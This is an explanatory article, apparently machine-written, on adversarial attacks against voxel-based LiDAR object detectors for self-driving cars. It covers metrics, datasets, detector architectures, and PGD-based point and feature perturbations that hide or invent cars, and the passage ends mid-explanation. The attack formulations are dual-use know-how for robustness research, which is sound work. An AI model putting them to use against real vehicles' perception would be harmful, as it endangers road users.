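# Adversarial perturbation of voxel features in LiDAR object detectors

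## What does a LiDAR detector report, and what is an adversarial perturbation?

LiDAR (light detection and ranging) is a laser sensor that measures distances. Self-driving cars use it to scan their surroundings, and a neural network called an object detector finds the cars, pedestrians and cyclists in the scan. Many detectors first sort the scan's points into small boxes, called voxels, and compute a list of numbers, the voxel feature, for each one. The rest of the network uses those numbers to detect objects. An adversarial perturbation of voxel features is a deliberate change to these numbers that makes the detector miss a vehicle or report one that does not exist.

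One way to interfere with such a detector is a point attack, which moves, adds or removes points in the scan and thereby changes the features. Another is a direct feature attack, which changes the features without changing the scan. Comparing the two requires knowing what a scan contains, how researchers count a detector's mistakes, and how an attacker chooses what to change.

### From laser pulse to point cloud

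A LiDAR sends out a pulse of laser light and times the echo. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, give the distance as

$$d = \frac{ct}{2},$$

where c is the speed of light and t the round-trip time. The 2 is there because the light travels out and back. An echo after 200 nanoseconds therefore means a surface 30 metres away, and an error of 2 centimetres corresponds to a timing error of little more than a tenth of a nanosecond.

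The sensor repeats this measurement many thousands of times while it spins. *Vision meets Robotics*, by Geiger, Lenz and colleagues, describes the scanner used to record KITTI, a driving dataset that attack researchers still use heavily. The scanner has 64 laser beams at different vertical angles, turns ten times a second, reaches 120 metres and measures distance to within about 2 centimetres. One full turn gives one scan, or frame.

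For every echo the sensor has a range r, a horizontal angle α (the azimuth) and a vertical angle φ (the inclination). Trigonometry turns these into ordinary coordinates:

$$x = r\cos\varphi\cos\alpha,\quad y = r\cos\varphi\sin\alpha,\quad z = r\sin\varphi.$$

The strength of the echo gives a fourth number, the intensity, which depends partly on how reflective the surface is. Together, these points form the point cloud. A KITTI scan averages about 120,000 points, each with x, y, z and intensity. Only r and the intensity come from the scene, because the direction of the beam fixes the two angles. Editing x, y and z freely on a computer can therefore easily produce a cloud that no LiDAR would return.

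Most LiDAR points land close to the sensor, and distant objects get only a few (Mao, Shi and colleagues, 2023, *3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*). In *nuScenes*, Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues (2019) counted up to 12,000 points on a labelled object 3 metres away and at most about 100 on one at 80 metres.

### How researchers score a detector

A detector turns the point cloud into a list of boxes. Seven numbers describe each box: the three coordinates of its centre, its length, width and height, and its rotation about the vertical axis. Each box also has a class, such as "car", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The network often produces several overlapping boxes for the same car, so a step called non-maximum suppression keeps the most confident one and deletes the others that overlap it heavily. The operator then sets a confidence threshold and ignores all boxes below it.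 An attack can therefore hide a car just by pushing its score below the threshold.

To decide whether a box is right, researchers compare it with boxes that human annotators have drawn. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the volume that two boxes share divided by the volume they cover together:

$$\text{IoU}(A,B) = \frac{\text{Volume}(A\cap B)}{\text{Volume}(A\cup B)}.$$

If a car is 4 metres long and the predicted box is exactly the right size but half a metre too far forward, the two boxes share 3.5 metres of length out of 4.5, so the IoU is 0.78. If the offset is a full metre, the IoU falls to 3/5, or 0.6. With a required IoU of 0.7, only the prediction with the half-metre offset counts as correct.

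A real object without a matching box is a missed detection (a false negative), and a box without a matching object is a false detection (a false positive). The box that sits a metre off counts as both, so when an attack paper reports a large drop in accuracy, the detector may still be finding the cars but putting their boxes in the wrong place.

Any count of mistakes depends on the confidence threshold, so researchers prefer a score that covers all thresholds. Precision is the share of reported boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds. Suppose a scene has four cars and the detector returns five boxes. Going down the list from the most confident box gives:

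| Confidence | Matches a real car? | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | yes | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | yes | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | no | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | yes | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.3 | no | 0.60 | 0.75 |

Average precision (AP) is the area under the curve of precision against recall. At each recall level r it uses the best precision p available at that recall or any higher one:

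$$AP = \int_0^1 \max_{r' \ge r} p(r')\,dr.$$

Here the best precision is 1 up to a recall of 0.5, then 0.75 up to a recall of 0.75. Beyond that it is zero, because the detector misses the fourth car at every threshold. The AP is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.69. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of the APs over all classes, so it equals the AP when cars are the only class.

If an attack hides the car that had a score of 0.8 and makes the detector report a nonexistent car with a score of 0.95, the AP falls to 0.25. Because detectors differ in their clean accuracy, *A Comprehensive Study of the Robustness for LiDAR-based 3D Object Detectors* (Zhang, Hou and Yuan, 2022) compares them by the mAP ratio, which is mAP under attack divided by mAP on clean data. In this example, the ratio is 0.25/0.69, or 36%. A lower ratio means a stronger attack or a more fragile detector.

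The ratio is convenient, but it doesn't show which mistake the detector made. In the same example, the vanished car alone would give 61% and the invented car alone 70%, but a reader given only one of those figures couldn't tell which error had produced it. The ratio also doesn't reflect distance. Mao and colleagues object that AP counts a missed car just ahead much like a missed car far down the road, although the nearby one is far more dangerous.

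### KITTI, nuScenes and Waymo

Nearly all the numbers in this field come from three public datasets. These differ in their sensors and, more problematically, in their criteria for a correct detection. The point counts in the table come from a comparison in *Scalability in Perception for Autonomous Driving* (Sun, Kretzschmar and colleagues, 2019), which introduced the Waymo Open Dataset.

| | KITTI | nuScenes | Waymo |
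|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded in | Karlsruhe | Boston, Singapore | San Francisco, Phoenix, Mountain View |
| LiDAR | one, 64 beams, 10 turns a second | one, 32 beams, 20 turns a second | five: one long-range, four short-range |
| Average points per frame | 120,000 | 34,000 | 177,000 |
| Main classes scored | car, pedestrian, cyclist | ten classes | vehicle, pedestrian, cyclist |
| Matching rule | IoU of 0.7 for cars, 0.5 for the others | distance between box centres | IoU of 0.7 for vehicles, 0.5 for the others |

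KITTI is the smallest of the datasets, with 7,481 training scans and 7,518 test scans according to its *Object Detection Evaluation*. The annotators labelled only objects that the front camera could see. Researchers commonly split the training scans into 3,712 for training and 3,769 for validation, and Zhang and colleagues measure their mAP ratios on the validation scans. Since October 2019, the organisers have sampled the precision curve at 40 recall levels instead of 11, according to KITTI's *Object Detection Evaluation 2012*, so raw AP values from before and after that date are hard to compare. The change affects a mAP ratio less, because both mAP values in the ratio are calculated the same way.

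For nuScenes, Caesar and colleagues dropped IoU. A box matches an object of the same class if their centres lie within a set distance on the ground, and the score is averaged over four such distances (0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres) and the ten classes. They dropped IoU because a small position error can reduce it to zero for something as narrow as a pedestrian or a bicycle. *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation*, a 2026 detection paper that uses the same protocol, adds that a sparse scan often does not contain enough information to determine an object's exact extent.

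Waymo's scans are the densest, partly because the data include the first two echoes of each pulse. The official rules in Waymo's *3D Detection* put objects with one to five points in the harder level and normally put those with more than five in the easier level. The dataset remains a standard test, and *STELLAR* (2026), a study of very large perception models, reports its results on it.

Whether an attack counts as successful can depend on the matching rule. If a perturbation shifts the box of a 4-metre car forward by 0.8 metres, the IoU drops to 0.67, so under the KITTI and Waymo rules the car counts as missed and the box as a false positive. Under the nuScenes rule, the same box still matches at three of the four distance thresholds. An attack that mostly displaces boxes will therefore look much stronger on KITTI than on nuScenes, even if it has the same effect on both detectors.

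### How an attack picks its changes

Training a detector involves adjusting its weights, the numbers inside the network, to lower the loss, a number that measures how far the output is from the human labels. To create an adversarial perturbation, an attacker leaves the weights unchanged and alters the input slightly in a direction that raises the loss. Zhang and colleagues credit Szegedy and colleagues with first showing, in 2013, that neural networks are vulnerable to such perturbations.

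The direction comes from the gradient, the list of slopes that records how much the loss would rise for a tiny change in each input number. Software computes it by backpropagation, the same procedure that training uses. The fast gradient method takes one step along the gradient. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard strong attack, takes many small steps and enforces a size limit after each. Write X for the clean point cloud, Y for the true boxes and L for the loss. PGD starts from X plus a small random shift and repeats

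$$X^{t+1} = \text{Clip}_{X,\epsilon}\left\{X^{t} + \alpha\,\frac{\nabla L(X^{t},Y)}{\lVert\nabla L(X^{t},Y)\rVert_2}\right\}.$$

The fraction is the gradient scaled to length one, and α sets the size of the step. Clip leaves a point unchanged if it is within a distance ε of its original position. Otherwise, it moves the point straight back towards that position until it is exactly ε away. If ε is 5 centimetres, a point that has moved 8 centimetres ends up 5 centimetres from where it started. The method's name includes "descent" because Zhang and colleagues minimise the negative of the loss, plus a penalty on the size of the change. They run 40 steps with α = ε/30 and try values of ε from 0.5 to 10 centimetres.

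This version is untargeted, which means the attacker tries to increase the loss without aiming for a particular error. To hide a particular car or make the detector report a nonexistent one at a chosen location, the attacker replaces L with a function that rewards that outcome. The same method applies to voxel features, except that X stands for the features and ε limits how much a feature changes instead of how far a point moves.

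Whether a perturbation is "small" depends on the norm the attacker chooses, which is a rule for measuring the size of a list of numbers. The ℓ2 norm is straight-line length, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest single entry, ignoring sign. A point that moves 3 centimetres in x and 4 in y has moved 5 centimetres by the ℓ2 norm and 4 by the ℓ∞ norm. It matters even more whether the limit applies to each point or to the whole cloud, so "ε = 5 cm" can describe very different attacks in two papers. If all 120,000 points of a KITTI scan move by 5 centimetres, the ℓ2 norm per point is 5 centimetres, but the ℓ2 norm of the entire change is about 17 metres.

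Zhang and colleagues argue that changes of this kind are plausible even without an attacker, because real LiDAR measurements contain errors. The smallest changes are about the size of real errors, since KITTI's scanner is only accurate to about 2 centimetres. But a perturbation is adversarial because of the directions chosen for it. Nothing makes sensor noise push thousands of points in precisely the directions that raise the loss, so robustness to noise is a much weaker property than robustness to PGD.

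PGD uses the model's gradients, so the attacker needs access to the model. Researchers call an attack white-box if the attacker has the target detector's weights and gradients, and black-box if not. A black-box attacker can send the detector many inputs and observe the outputs, or can compute the perturbation on another model and hope that it also works on the target, which is called transfer. The white-box setting suits researchers who want to study the worst case. Black-box access seems a more realistic assumption for an outsider attacking a commercial car.

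Zhang and colleagues study black-box attacks by transferring perturbations between models, and find that transfer between detectors works to some degree. Perturbations they computed on PointRCNN and 3DSSD, two detectors that process raw points without voxels, were especially effective against other models. Perturbations from a model trained on a different dataset were in most cases no more effective than those computed on the target itself. But against voxel-based detectors, perturbations computed on a model for a different task did considerably more damage than those computed on the detector itself. This is odd, because white-box access should be an advantage. It suggests that the gradient of a voxel-based detector is a poor guide to where an attacker should move the points.

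## Why are points sorted into voxels, and how does a voxel get its features?

Voxel-based detectors sort points into a grid because convolution, the operation behind most image recognition, needs one. A convolution slides a filter, a small block of trained weights, over the image. At each position, the network multiplies the weights by the pixel values underneath and adds up the products. A filter that responds to a vertical edge responds to it anywhere in the image, so the network has to learn to detect that edge only once.

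In 3D the filter is a block of cells, often 3 × 3 × 3. Gammelli and colleagues write its output at cell (i, j, k) as

$$Y_{i,j,k} = \sum_{u}\sum_{v}\sum_{w} X_{i+u,\,j+v,\,k+w}\;W_{u,v,w} + b,$$

where X is the input grid, W the filter's weights and b a trained constant. The formula only makes sense if every cell has a neighbour at each offset (u, v, w).

A LiDAR scan is a list of points, and consecutive points on the list may be far apart in space. Shuffling the list leaves the scene unchanged, but it would change the output of a network that reads the points in order. The number of points also differs from scan to scan. Their density is uneven, mainly because the laser beams spread out from the sensor, as *Point Density Aware Voxels for LiDAR 3D Object Detection* (2022) explains. Two beams 0.4 degrees apart hit a wall 7 centimetres apart at a distance of 10 metres, but 35 centimetres apart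 at 50 metres.

Point-based detectors such as PointRCNN don't use a grid. They pick a subset of the points, collect the neighbours within a set radius of each, and run a small network on every group. This preserves exact positions, but it is slow. They usually pick the subset by repeatedly adding the point farthest from those already chosen. Mao and colleagues call this step a bottleneck, because each choice depends on the previous ones and a graphics processor (GPU) can't make them in parallel. Work on faster versions continues. *PointLAM* (2026) presents one, but even it describes voxel-based detection as a mainstream approach.

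Sorting points into a grid of voxels gives each cell a fixed place and fixed neighbours, and the order of the points no longer matters. However, all the points in a cell have to share one feature, and how much information this loses depends on what the feature contains. *VoxelNet* (Zhou and Tuzel, 2017) mentions earlier systems that recorded only whether a cell was occupied, and others that computed six statistics from its points. If the feature records only occupancy, a point can move anywhere within its cell without changing it. A feature that includes coordinates keeps some position information finer than the grid, so moving a point within its cell still has some effect.

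### Voxel size

Smaller voxels preserve more detail but need more memory. Halving the edge of a voxel in all three directions gives eight times as many voxels. In an example from Gammelli and colleagues, a scene of 100 × 100 × 10 metres with 10-centimetre voxels has 100 million voxels in each layer of the network.

*Searching Efficient 3D Architectures with Sparse Point-Voxel Convolution* (2020) reports that a network that stored every voxel could handle at most 128 × 128 × 128 voxels on a GPU with 12 GB of memory. For a scene the size of the one in Gammelli's example, each voxel would be about 0.8 metres long and wide, so a typical car would be two voxels across. To use 5-centimetre voxels, the network had to process the scene in 244 pieces, which took more than 35 seconds. A version that skipped empty voxels processed the whole scene at that resolution in 85 milliseconds.

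Large cells reduce accuracy most for small objects. Ye, Xu and Cao (2020) describe cell size as hard to balance because large cells are fast to process but blur the shape and position of small objects. In *PointPillars*, Lang, Vora and colleagues (2018) varied the width of their cells from 12 to 28 centimetres. With wider cells, accuracy barely changed for cars and fell mostly for pedestrians and cyclists.

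### VoxelNet, step by step

Before VoxelNet, engineers chose by hand which statistics would describe a voxel. VoxelNet, by Zhou and Tuzel, instead learns the features together with the rest of the network. Their car detector works as follows.

VoxelNet keeps points up to 70.4 metres ahead of the sensor, up to 40 metres to either side, and from 3 metres below it to 1 metre above. It divides this space into voxels 0.2 metres long, 0.2 metres wide and 0.4 metres high, so the grid is 352 voxels long, 400 wide and 10 high, or 1,408,000 in all. It discards points outside the camera's view because KITTI has no labels there.

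The software goes through the points once and puts each into its voxel. If a voxel has more than 35 points, VoxelNet keeps a random 35. This saves computation and reduces the imbalance between crowded voxels near the sensor and sparse ones far away. The cap is 45 when detecting pedestrians and cyclists.

The cap probably affects few voxels. *Focal Loss in 3D Object Detection* (2018) reports about 5,300 non-empty voxels in this grid for a KITTI scan. Lang and colleagues estimate that about a tenth of a scan lies within the camera's view, which would be about 12,000 points. The average would then be a little over two points per non-empty voxel, although a voxel on a nearby car can hold far more.

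**Seven inputs per point.** Each point starts with its three coordinates and its intensity, here written ρ. VoxelNet computes the centroid of the voxel's points, (v_x, v_y, v_z), which is simply their average position, and adds each point's offset from it:

$$\hat{p}_i = [\,x_i,\;y_i,\;z_i,\;\rho_i,\;x_i-v_x,\;y_i-v_y,\;z_i-v_z\,].$$

The coordinates locate the point in the scene, and the offsets describe the shape of the surface inside the voxel. A piece of car door has similar offsets at 10 metres and at 30, although the number of points differs.

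**The first encoding layer.** A linear layer turns the seven inputs into 16 numbers, each a weighted sum of the seven plus a constant. Batch normalization then rescales each of the 16 channels, using averages gathered during training, and a rectified linear unit (ReLU) replaces negative values with zero. Every point in every voxel goes through the same weights. If f_i is the result for point i, VoxelNet summarises the voxel by taking the largest value in each channel c:

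$$g_c = \max_i f_{i,c}.$$

This is the elementwise maximum, so different channels may take their values from different points. The order of the points doesn't affect a maximum, so it doesn't affect g. The design comes from PointNet, an earlier network for small point clouds of about a thousand points, and VoxelNet in effect runs a tiny PointNet inside each voxel.

VoxelNet appends g to each point's own 16 numbers, so each point now has 32, half about itself and half about its voxel. A second layer of the same kind turns the 32 numbers into 64 and appends their maximum over the voxel's points, which gives 128. From the second layer on, each point's values depend on the other points in its voxel, so the network can use relations between points. A last linear layer with normalization and ReLU maps the 128 numbers to 128 new ones, and a final maximum over the points gives the voxel feature, a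 single list of 128 numbers.

The three linear layers have 7 × 16, 32 × 64 and 128 × 128 weights, fewer than 19,000 in total, not counting biases and normalization parameters.

VoxelNet now has a list of features and the grid position of each. Together they represent a sparse 4D tensor of size 128 × 10 × 400 × 352. The full tensor has 180 million entries, but almost all of them are zero, since 5,300 occupied voxels fill fewer than 700,000.

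VoxelNet has to write out the full array, including all its zeros, before it can apply ordinary 3D convolutions. Three middle convolutional layers then combine neighbouring voxels, shrinking the height from 10 levels to 5, then 3, then 2, and reducing the channels from 128 to 64. Stacking the channels of the two remaining levels gives a flat grid of 400 × 352 cells with 128 channels, called the bird's-eye-view feature map. Each cell represents a 20-centimetre square of ground but contains information from a wider area, because the filters span neighbouring cells.

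The last part, the region proposal network, is an ordinary 2D network. It processes the map at three increasingly coarse resolutions, brings the results back to a common size and joins them. Each location has two preset boxes, called anchors, which are 3.9 metres long, 1.6 metres wide and 1.56 metres high, with one turned 90 degrees from the other. For each anchor, the network outputs a score for the presence of a car and seven corrections to the box. The corrections to horizontal position are in units of the anchor's diagonal, about 4.2 metres, so a change of 0.1 in one of these outputs moves the box by about 42 centimetres.

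To test VoxelNet's learned features, Zhou and Tuzel trained a comparison model with hand-crafted ones. On KITTI's validation scans at moderate difficulty, VoxelNet's 3D AP was 65.5 for cars and 53.4 for pedestrians, while the comparison model reached 59.8 and 40.2. The experiment doesn't show how much of the difference came from the learned features, because the comparison model also used 2D convolutions in place of 3D ones.

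The encoder can take any numbers attached to a point. *MVX-Net* (Sindagi, Zhou and Tuzel, 2019) added 16 numbers from a camera image to each point's seven inputs, making 23, and the AP for cars at moderate difficulty rose from 65.7 to 73.3.

### Skipping the empty voxels

VoxelNet took 225 milliseconds per scan, so it could process only four or five scans a second, while KITTI's scanner produced ten. The feature encoder took 20 milliseconds and the middle convolutions took 170, and most of the convolutions' work was multiplying by zero.

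*SECOND* (Yan, Mao and Li, 2018) kept VoxelNet's grid and type of encoder but replaced the middle layers with sparse convolutions. A sparse convolution computes an output only where the filter covers at least one occupied voxel. The software first builds a table listing which occupied input voxels contribute to which output voxels for each position in the filter. It then gathers those inputs, multiplies them by the weights and adds the products to the corresponding outputs.

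A weakness of sparse convolution is that the occupied region grows with each layer. A 3 × 3 × 3 filter that moves one voxel at a time touches a single occupied voxel from 27 positions, so one layer yields 27 occupied voxels and two layers yield 125. Submanifold convolution prevents this growth by computing an output only where the input voxel at the same location is occupied, but information then can't cross a gap between two separate groups of voxels. SECOND therefore alternates several submanifold layers with one ordinary sparse layer that also reduces the height. When only one or two height levels remain, it fills the empty voxels with zeros and flattens the result into a bird's-eye-view feature map, as VoxelNet does.

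Yan and colleagues report that training was about four times faster, and detection about three times faster, with sparse convolution than with dense convolution. Mao and colleagues describe SECOND's network as the most widely used backbone, or main feature extractor, in voxel-based detectors.

Sparse convolution also made much smaller voxels practical. *PV-RCNN++* (2022) divides KITTI scans into 1600 × 1408 × 40 voxels, 64 times as many as VoxelNet. Over VoxelNet's detection range, that makes each voxel 5 centimetres long, 5 wide and 10 high. A full array of this size, with 128 4-byte numbers per voxel, would take up 46 GB.

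### The mean encoder

Because smaller voxels contain fewer points to summarise, many later implementations replace the learned encoder with an average. *Point-Voxel CNN for Efficient 3D Deep Learning* (2019) had already filled its grid by averaging the features of the points in each cell. The code in *mean vfe* does the same for a detector and has no trained weights.

For a voxel with n points, the mean encoder's output on KITTI is

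$$F = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\,[\,x_i,\;y_i,\;z_i,\;\rho_i\,].$$

Averaging gives each voxel four numbers instead of 128. *ConvNet-Generated Adversarial Perturbations for Evaluating 3D Object Detection Robustness* (Abraha, Graham-Knight and colleagues, 2025) describes the steps for the versions of SECOND and CenterPoint in mmdetection3d, a popular open-source toolbox. After voxelization, an encoder called HardSimpleVFE computes this average, and then the sparse convolutions are applied. On nuScenes, the feature has a fifth number, the average timestamp of the points.

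A mean-encoder feature consists of an averaged position and an averaged intensity, neither of which is learned. The first learned numbers appear in the convolutions, which in *PV-RCNN++* produce 16 channels at full resolution and later 32 and 64. The first entry of a mean-encoder feature is a distance in metres, so adding 0.05 to it shifts the averaged position by 5 centimetres, whereas the same change to the 37th number of a VoxelNet feature has no such plain meaning. The meaning of "a perturbation of voxel features" therefore depends on the encoder.

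When voxels are small, the average of a voxel's points is often close to a single point. By the rough estimate above, VoxelNet's occupied voxels contain about two points on average, and cutting each voxel into 64 smaller ones can only lower that number.

Detectors with the same name can have different voxel encoders. The original SECOND paper describes a learned encoder, but the common implementation averages the points in each voxel. *GeoFormer* (Jin, Su and colleagues, 2025) lists CenterPoint among detectors that encode voxels with a small trained network and pooling, but the version in Abraha and colleagues' experiments takes the average. Readers of attack papers therefore need to check the code or configuration to see which encoder was used.

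Many implementations still cap the number of points per voxel. MMCV, the library beneath mmdetection3d, defaults to a maximum of 35, and its documentation recommends a limit of 20,000 voxels for SECOND. The documentation also advises users to shuffle the points first, because the limit on voxels may drop some of them. A setting called dynamic voxelization removes the cap on points per voxel, and MMCV can average the points in each voxel under that setting too.

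### Three points in one voxel

The x coordinate alone is enough to show how the two encoders differ. In this example, a voxel extends from x = 10.00 to x = 10.05 metres and contains points at x = 10.01, 10.03 and 10.04.

The mean encoder gives

$$\frac{10.01 + 10.03 + 10.04}{3} = 10.027.$$

For the learned encoder, suppose there is a single layer with two channels and that training has produced these weights:

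$$A = \text{ReLU}(100x - 1000), \qquad B = \text{ReLU}(1003 - 100x).$$

Channel A grows as a point moves away from the sensor. Channel B is zero unless the point is closer than 10.03 metres, and within that range it grows as the point gets closer.

| Point | Channel A | Channel B |
|---|---|---|
| x = 10.01 | 1 | 2 |
| x = 10.03 | 3 | 0 |
| x = 10.04 | 4 | 0 |
| Maximum | 4 | 2 |

The learned feature is (4, 2). The point at 10.04 sets the first number, the point at 10.01 sets the second, and the middle point sets neither.

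If the middle point moves from 10.03 to 10.02, its channels become 2 and 1. Both are still below the maxima, so the learned feature stays the same, while the mean falls to 10.023. The mean encoder weights every point equally, so moving one of three points by a centimetre moves the feature by a third of a centimetre. Under the maximum, a point affects only the channels whose values it sets, and it receives gradient only through those channels.

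Averaging also loses information about how the points are arranged. Three points that all lie at the original average give the same mean of 10.027, although they describe a different surface. The toy learned encoder would distinguish the two cases, because its output would change from (4, 2) to about (2.7, 0.3).

A real VoxelNet encoder is more sensitive to the middle point than the toy version. Moving any point shifts the centroid, which changes the offsets of all the points in the voxel. The real encoder also has far more channels, so more points can set the value of at least one.

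### PointPillars

Lang and colleagues removed the 3D convolutions. Their detector, PointPillars, divides the ground into 16-centimetre squares and groups the points above each square into a pillar. Each point has nine inputs: the seven from VoxelNet and its horizontal offsets from the pillar's centre in x and y. The two extra inputs raised the mAP by half a percentage point.

A linear layer with normalization and ReLU turns each point's nine inputs into 64 numbers, and an elementwise maximum over the points in a pillar gives the pillar's feature. The detector then places each feature at its pillar's location on the ground, producing a 64-channel image that an ordinary 2D network can process. Only 6,000 to 9,000 pillars in a KITTI scan, about 3% of the total, contain any points. PointPillars keeps at most 12,000 pillars and 100 points in each.

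The table compares the three detectors as Lang and colleagues report them. The last column is the 3D AP for cars on KITTI's test scans at moderate difficulty.

| Detector | Cell (length × width × height) | Scans per second | AP for cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| VoxelNet | 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.4 m | 4.4 | 65.1 |
| SECOND | 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.4 m | 20 | 73.7 |
| PointPillars | 0.16 × 0.16 m × full height | 62 | 75.0 |

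The speeds were measured on different hardware and software, so only large differences are informative. Lang and colleagues also report that VoxelNet's encoder takes 190 milliseconds and their own takes 1.3. The 190 is probably too high, because it equals the 20 milliseconds that Zhou and Tuzel report for the encoder plus the 170 they report for the middle convolutions.

A more useful experiment in the same paper varied only the encoder and the cell size, keeping the rest of the network and the training the same, so it gives the clearest evidence here of what learned features add. The scores are bird's-eye-view mAP on KITTI's validation scans, and the fixed encoders are hand-crafted ones from earlier detectors.

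| Encoder | 0.16 m cells | 0.28 m cells |
|---|---|---|
| VoxelNet (learned) | 74.4 | 71.9 |
| PointPillars (learned) | 73.7 | 72.0 |
| MV3D (fixed) | 72.8 | 67.6 |
| PIXOR (fixed) | 72.9 | 65.6 |
| Complex-YOLO (fixed) | 72.0 | 66.9 |

PointPillars' learned encoder beats the best fixed one by less than one percentage point with small cells, but by more than four with large cells. Lang and colleagues attribute the wider gap to large cells holding more points, which a fixed formula can't describe well. They didn't test the mean encoder, but the trend fits its later popularity, since a learned encoder adds little when voxels are only 5 centimetres wide.

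### CenterPoint

*Center-based 3D Object Detection and Tracking* (Yin, Zhou and Krähenbühl, 2020) changed the output end of the detector. Its model, CenterPoint, takes the bird's-eye-view feature map from a VoxelNet-style or PointPillars-style backbone and replaces the anchors with a heatmap for each class. Each heatmap is a grid of values between 0 and 1, and the network is trained to produce a smooth peak at the centre of every labelled object. When the detector runs, each cell with a higher value than its eight neighbours becomes a candidate object, and that value determines the candidate's confidence.

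Separate branches of the network predict the rest of the box from the same location: its height above ground, three dimensions, rotation and velocity. Another branch predicts a small horizontal shift within the cell, which recovers some of the precision lost to the grid. An optional second stage reads the map again at the predicted centre and at the middle of each of the box's four sides, then corrects the box and its score. Yin and colleagues added this stage because the sensor often sees only the side of a car, so the features at the centre may contain little information about where the car ends.

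Replacing anchors with centres raised mAP by 3 to 4 points in otherwise similar networks. For Waymo, CenterPoint uses voxels 10 centimetres long and wide and 15 centimetres high. With a range of 75.2 metres in every direction, its grid has about 90 million voxels, nearly all of them empty.

### Voxel detectors in 2025 and 2026

The older detectors are still in use, especially in attack research. *Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Chandorkar, Krink and colleagues, 2026) compares two of them with two newer ones. These are their scores on clean data.

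| Detector | Cells | Final stage | mAP on nuScenes | mAP on Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars | pillars | anchors | 35.9 | 58.4 |
| CenterPoint | voxels | centre heatmap | 58.0 | 67.8 |
| PillarNeSt | pillars | centre heatmap | 66.9 | 66.2 |
| FocalFormer3D | voxels | transformer | 70.5 | 71.9 |

PillarNeSt encodes each pillar using both the maximum and the average, so that it loses less information than it would with the maximum alone. In the three-point example, the middle point would then affect the encoder's output. PillarNeSt also uses a 2D network that was first trained on photographs. FocalFormer3D is designed to find objects that earlier detectors miss. Its final stage is a transformer, a network that uses trained attention weights to relate distant parts of its input.

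Most new designs change the processing after the encoder. *Dual Architecture Fusion Vehicle Lidar 3D Target Detection* (2026) sends the voxel features through two branches, one with sparse convolutions and one with a transformer. Both reduce the resolution eightfold, then flatten the result into a bird's-eye-view feature map. If the voxels are 5 centimetres wide, the map cells are 40 centimetres wide, and a typical car covers about ten by four cells.

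VoxelNeXt predicts boxes directly from the sparse voxel features, without the map, so no stage of the detector fills in the empty cells. *SparseVoxelDet* (2026) applies the same idea to detecting drones with event cameras, which record changes in brightness instead of full images.

Jin and colleagues argue that an encoder made of a small network followed by pooling discards too much detail about how the points are arranged. Their GeoFormer encodes the points with a graph-based transformer instead.

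In most detectors, a voxel has a feature only if a laser point fell inside it, but *3DTMDet* (2026) also gives features to some empty voxels. A laser beam stops at the first surface it hits, so the space just behind a point is unknown and often part of the same object. The detector therefore copies each occupied voxel's feature into three neighbours on the side away from the sensor, runs a convolution and keeps the highest-ranked results.

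## How can changed features hide a car or invent one?

A detector's output for a point cloud X is G(E(X)), where E turns the point cloud into voxel features and G is the rest of the network. An attacker can change either the points or the features, and can judge the change by its effect on either the predicted boxes or the features.

### Three attacks as optimization problems

Let J be a loss that is low when the detector makes the mistake the attacker wants. A point attack looks for a changed point cloud X′ that solves

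$$\min_{X'}\; J\big(G(E(X'))\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad d(X,X')\le\epsilon.$$

Here d measures the change to the points, such as the largest distance any point moves. Zhang and colleagues use PGD this way. *LiDAR-SHIELD* (2026), a framework for testing LiDAR models, also relies on point attacks for 3D detection. Its white-box attacks move, remove or add points, and its black-box attack searches for changes without gradients.

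A feature-aimed point attack also changes the points, but its loss K depends on features inside the detector:

$$\min_{X'}\; K\big(E(X')\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad d(X,X')\le\epsilon.$$

If the features come from a layer deeper than the voxel encoder, E includes everything up to that layer. Chandorkar and colleagues describe an attack by Long and colleagues that weakens the features contributing most to detection and strengthens those contributing least. The aim is to make the attack less dependent on one detector's structure, so that the changed points also fool other detectors. Some attacks combine K with J. *Transferable universal adversarial attack against 3D object detection with latent feature disruption* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that suppresses the detections and disrupts the outputs of early layers at the same time. The attack computes one perturbation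 for all scans and stores it in voxel units.

A direct feature attack leaves the points alone and adds a perturbation δ to the features:

$$\min_{\delta}\; J\big(G(E(X)+\delta)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert\delta\rVert_p\le\epsilon.$$

Abraha and colleagues add δ between the mean encoder and the sparse convolutions. They add it there because voxelization isn't differentiable, so gradients can't pass back through it to the points. Their J is the negative of the detector's training loss, plus penalties that keep δ small and evenly spread.

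In *Adversarial Attacks On Multi-Agent Communication*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2021) perturb features at a later stage. In their driving experiments, vehicles send each other bird's-eye-view feature maps, and the attacker adds δ to the map it sends. Here, E includes all the layers that produce the map, and G includes the step that merges the maps from different vehicles.

| Attack | What changes | What the loss measures |
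|---|---|---|
| Point attack | points | detector's output |
| Feature-aimed point attack | points | internal features, sometimes also the output |
| Direct feature attack | features | detector's output |

If every permitted change to the points alters the features by at most ε, a direct feature attack with limit ε can make every feature change that a point attack can, and usually many more. The best direct attack is therefore at least as strong as the best point attack. This makes direct attacks useful for worst-case testing, even though some of the features they produce may not correspond to any possible scan.

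### From a voxel feature to a detection

Each of VoxelNet's three middle layers can spread a change in one voxel feature by one cell in every horizontal direction. The change can therefore affect 7 × 7 cells of the bird's-eye-view feature map, an area of 1.4 by 1.4 metres.

The 2D network that processes the map spreads the change further. In Zhou and Tuzel's design, each of the network's three blocks first halves the resolution. In the last block a cell is 1.6 metres wide, so a 3 × 3 filter covers an area 4.8 metres wide. Changing the features of a wall or a parked car can therefore affect the score of a different car nearby.

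Detectors with sparse convolutions spread the change less evenly. Submanifold layers pass it only to occupied neighbours, while ordinary sparse layers also carry it into empty voxels. This probably makes it harder to invent a car on an empty patch of road by changing existing voxel features, because there may be few to change besides those of the road surface. An attacker who can write to the bird's-eye-view map doesn't have this problem, because every cell has a feature.

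To score an anchor, a typical detection head computes a weighted sum a of the features and converts it with the sigmoid function,

$$\sigma(a)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a}}.$$

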